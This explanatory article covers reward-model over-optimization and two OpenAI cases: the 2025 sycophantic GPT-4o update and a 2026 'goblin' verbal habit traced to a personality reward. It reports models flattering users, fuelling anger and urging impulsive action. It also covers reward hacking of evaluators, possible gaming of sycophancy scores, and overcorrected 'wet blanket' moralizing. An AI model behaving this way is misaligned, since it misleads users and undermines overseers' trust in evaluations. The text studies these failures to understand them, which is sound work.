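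*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways to combine scores from several reward models: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. With best-of-n, all three improved final performance by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, averaging still led to over-optimization, but the other two methods, which are more cautious, did not. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. The KL penalty may therefore be more useful with an ensemble than it was alone in the 2022 experiments.

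Running several reward models takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024) instead gave one model three separate output layers and found that it did about as well as three full models. Neither kind of ensemble helps much with an error that all its members share. If raters usually preferred apologetic responses, every reward model trained on their choices will probably reward apologies.

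### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

A developer can also pause training, collect new comparisons of what the policy writes now, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

k · (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four stages raise the predicted gain from 1.8 to 4.3. Because the benefit grows with log k, going from two stages to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, so it must fail once the stages are short enough.

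*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a simulated judge. Over-optimization generally decreased from round to round, and the improvements got smaller, as the formula predicts. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimization, even with new labels.

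Huang and colleagues tried to get some of this benefit without new labels. Their reward model also receives the policy's internal activity, and they update a small part of it after every training step. They compared this with a frozen reward model and with one whose final scoring layer alone kept learning. LLM judges gave the trained policies these win rates:

| Reward model during training | Chat (%) | Summaries (%) |
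|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Only the final layer updated | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Policy's activity added, small part updated | 34.5 | 81.6 |

The gains are substantial, but the updates rely on the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, the method treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If the reward model already scores apologies too highly, the apologetic response will often be the preferred one, and the update will strengthen the error. The win rates don't show whether the method would have prevented the collapse in the apology case.

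## Two ChatGPT updates: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2026

OpenAI has traced two noticeable changes in ChatGPT's behavior to the rewards used in training. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why its models had started mentioning goblins so often.

### A reward based on thumbs

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year. For each one, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning used several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the responses. The weight of each signal affected how the model behaved.

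The April update changed how the model handled user feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable responses, as raters did in some of the preference datasets. ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

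Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response, so the rating doesn't show whether they would have preferred a franker one. Like a preference label, it doesn't record the user's reason. The rating may also depend on the subject or the user's mood, and there is no second response to the same prompt to cancel out these effects. OpenAI has not said how it converted the ratings into a reward or how much weight it gave them.

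Changes that look harmless one at a time can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a frank response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the new signal has 20% of the weight, the frank response wins 0.88 to 0.66. If OpenAI adds three such signals with 20% each, the flattering response wins 0.78 to 0.64.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, the update did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec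 discourages it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a high-scoring update because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and how much people use the product. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them.

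### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

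OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. In its longer second statement, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early and to announce small updates more fully. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

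### Criticism of OpenAI's account

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests. Willison (2025) argued in *2nd May 2025* that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. A sycophancy test would have caught this fault, but testers with the power to stop a release might also catch faults that nobody has thought to measure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the case as reward hacking, in which a model exploits its evaluators' quirks instead of improving its responses.

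A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), raises doubts about parts of OpenAI's account. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

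The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding.

The reward added in April can't explain GG's flattery, because GG was released in March. Either other parts of the training also encouraged flattery, or OpenAI had already used thumbs ratings in some form. The second is possible, because OpenAI's first statement described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it ordinarily used to teach its models.

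### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model addressed them in an oddly familiar way, so the company checked its responses for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. It does not give the starting rates, so "goblin" could have risen from four mentions per million responses to 11, or from four per thousand to 11.

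ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most of the mentions came from responses using the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which added a prompt telling the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

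The instructions could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful may well bring up goblins. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare responses written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with goblins or gremlins higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

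That figure is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons. OpenAI doesn't report how large the advantage was or how many datasets it checked. The smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring creatures. If the datasets were independent and the reward had no tendency to favor creatures, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 would occur about 3% of the time.

Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks lead to both goblins and high rewards. But responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing only the word "goblin" in a response and scoring it again, but it doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs, an LLM judge with a description of the personality, or something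 else.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written with the Nerdy instructions. But OpenAI found that during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions. For example, if the rate tripled from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 with the instructions, it might rise from 1 in 10,000 to almost 3 in 10,000 without them. The same network writes both kinds of response, so making a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

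Reusing the model's responses as training data can then spread the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin."
3. The model uses that word more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. OpenAI includes some of those responses in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate them.
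5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word, and the loop can begin again.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reward, the reused examples or both.

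OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4's reasoning version. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). An instruction like this suppresses the words without changing what the model learned.

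In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici objects that OpenAI gives no absolute rates or confidence intervals and doesn't separate the effects of the instructions, the reward and the fine-tuning data. Users may also have repeated the model's language in their own messages to it. Bogdanovici expects that a model stopped from mentioning goblins will develop another verbal habit, which could happen if the reward still favors conspicuous playfulness.

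### How strong the evidence is in each case

OpenAI has better evidence about the goblins than about the thumbs reward. It could count a specific word, find where it was concentrated, compare rewards for the same task and follow the word through training. Flattery is harder to count, and the April 2025 update changed several things at once. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. The 2025 case is better evidence about the decision to release, since OpenAI admitted that it had put user approval ahead of its testers' concerns.

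Neither case was a controlled experiment, and OpenAI investigated itself both times. It had data that outsiders lacked, but it chose which figures to publish. The over-optimization curve may not describe either case. OpenAI didn't publish measurements from different stages of training that would show whether quality had peaked.

Researchers can isolate the cause more cleanly in an experiment. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two model judges with different preferences, such as for elephants or tigers, scored the same responses. The researchers split the reward into a shared part c, the average of the two scores, and a part s, half the difference between them, and trained the policy on

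r = c + αs.

If the judges score a response 0.8 and 0.6, then c is 0.7 and s is 0.1. Setting α to 1 restores the first judge's score, while setting it to 0 removes that judge's particular preference. Removing s stopped the preference from passing to the policy in both settings where the researchers tried it, even though s accounted for only a few percent of the variation in the reward. A small quirk in a reward can therefore change a model. The effect can also be fragile, since in one case the preference no longer transferred after the researchers reworded the sentence describing it.

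It is hard to predict where such changes will spread. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested several ways to forecast how training one trait affects others. The best was to assume that a model would change as other models had after the same training. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlation between these forecasts and the actual changes was only 0.32. In one model, much of the change did not depend on which trait the researchers had targeted.

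### Sycophancy in newer models

After the rollback, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward for training GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The company does not say whether the offline test used the same scoring method as the reward. If it did, some of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning to get better scores without becoming less sycophantic.

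Anthropic measures sycophancy by scoring automated conversations from 1 to 10. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5, from about 4,000 conversations each. These scores can't be compared with OpenAI's. Reducing flattery can also go too far. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

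Even on a single test, the ranking of models depends on how the user disagrees. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each model judged short moral scenarios and then received a message that either stated the opposite view or challenged its answer without stating another view. The researchers measured how often the model changed its verdict after the message and subtracted how often it did so when simply asked again. The table gives the difference in percentage points for four models.

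| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the rankings from the two kinds of message had an average correlation of −0.01. Neither message shifted Opus 5's verdicts. A model can also give way far more often when it is unsure than its average suggests. On the ten scenarios where Sonnet 5's own verdicts were most divided, the stated opinion raised its rate of changing sides by 91.7 points. But changing a verdict isn't always a fault. When the test used arithmetic problems instead, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

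Results can also go out of date without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds in troubling conversations, found that the same programming interface produced the opposite pattern of behavior two months later. As of October 1, 2026, Wu and colleagues had found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

The broadest comparison suggests that sycophancy is common but not increasing. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the main experiment, with no upward trend over time. That chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial view.

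Whether companies profit from flattery is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions with or without a chatbot's advice. People found a more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. But in experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, people preferred and trusted assistants that validated their side of a personal conflict. The advice also made them less willing to apologize or make amends. Both results could be true if people like some validation but not exaggerated flattery, or if they want validation more in a quarrel than when choosing an investment.
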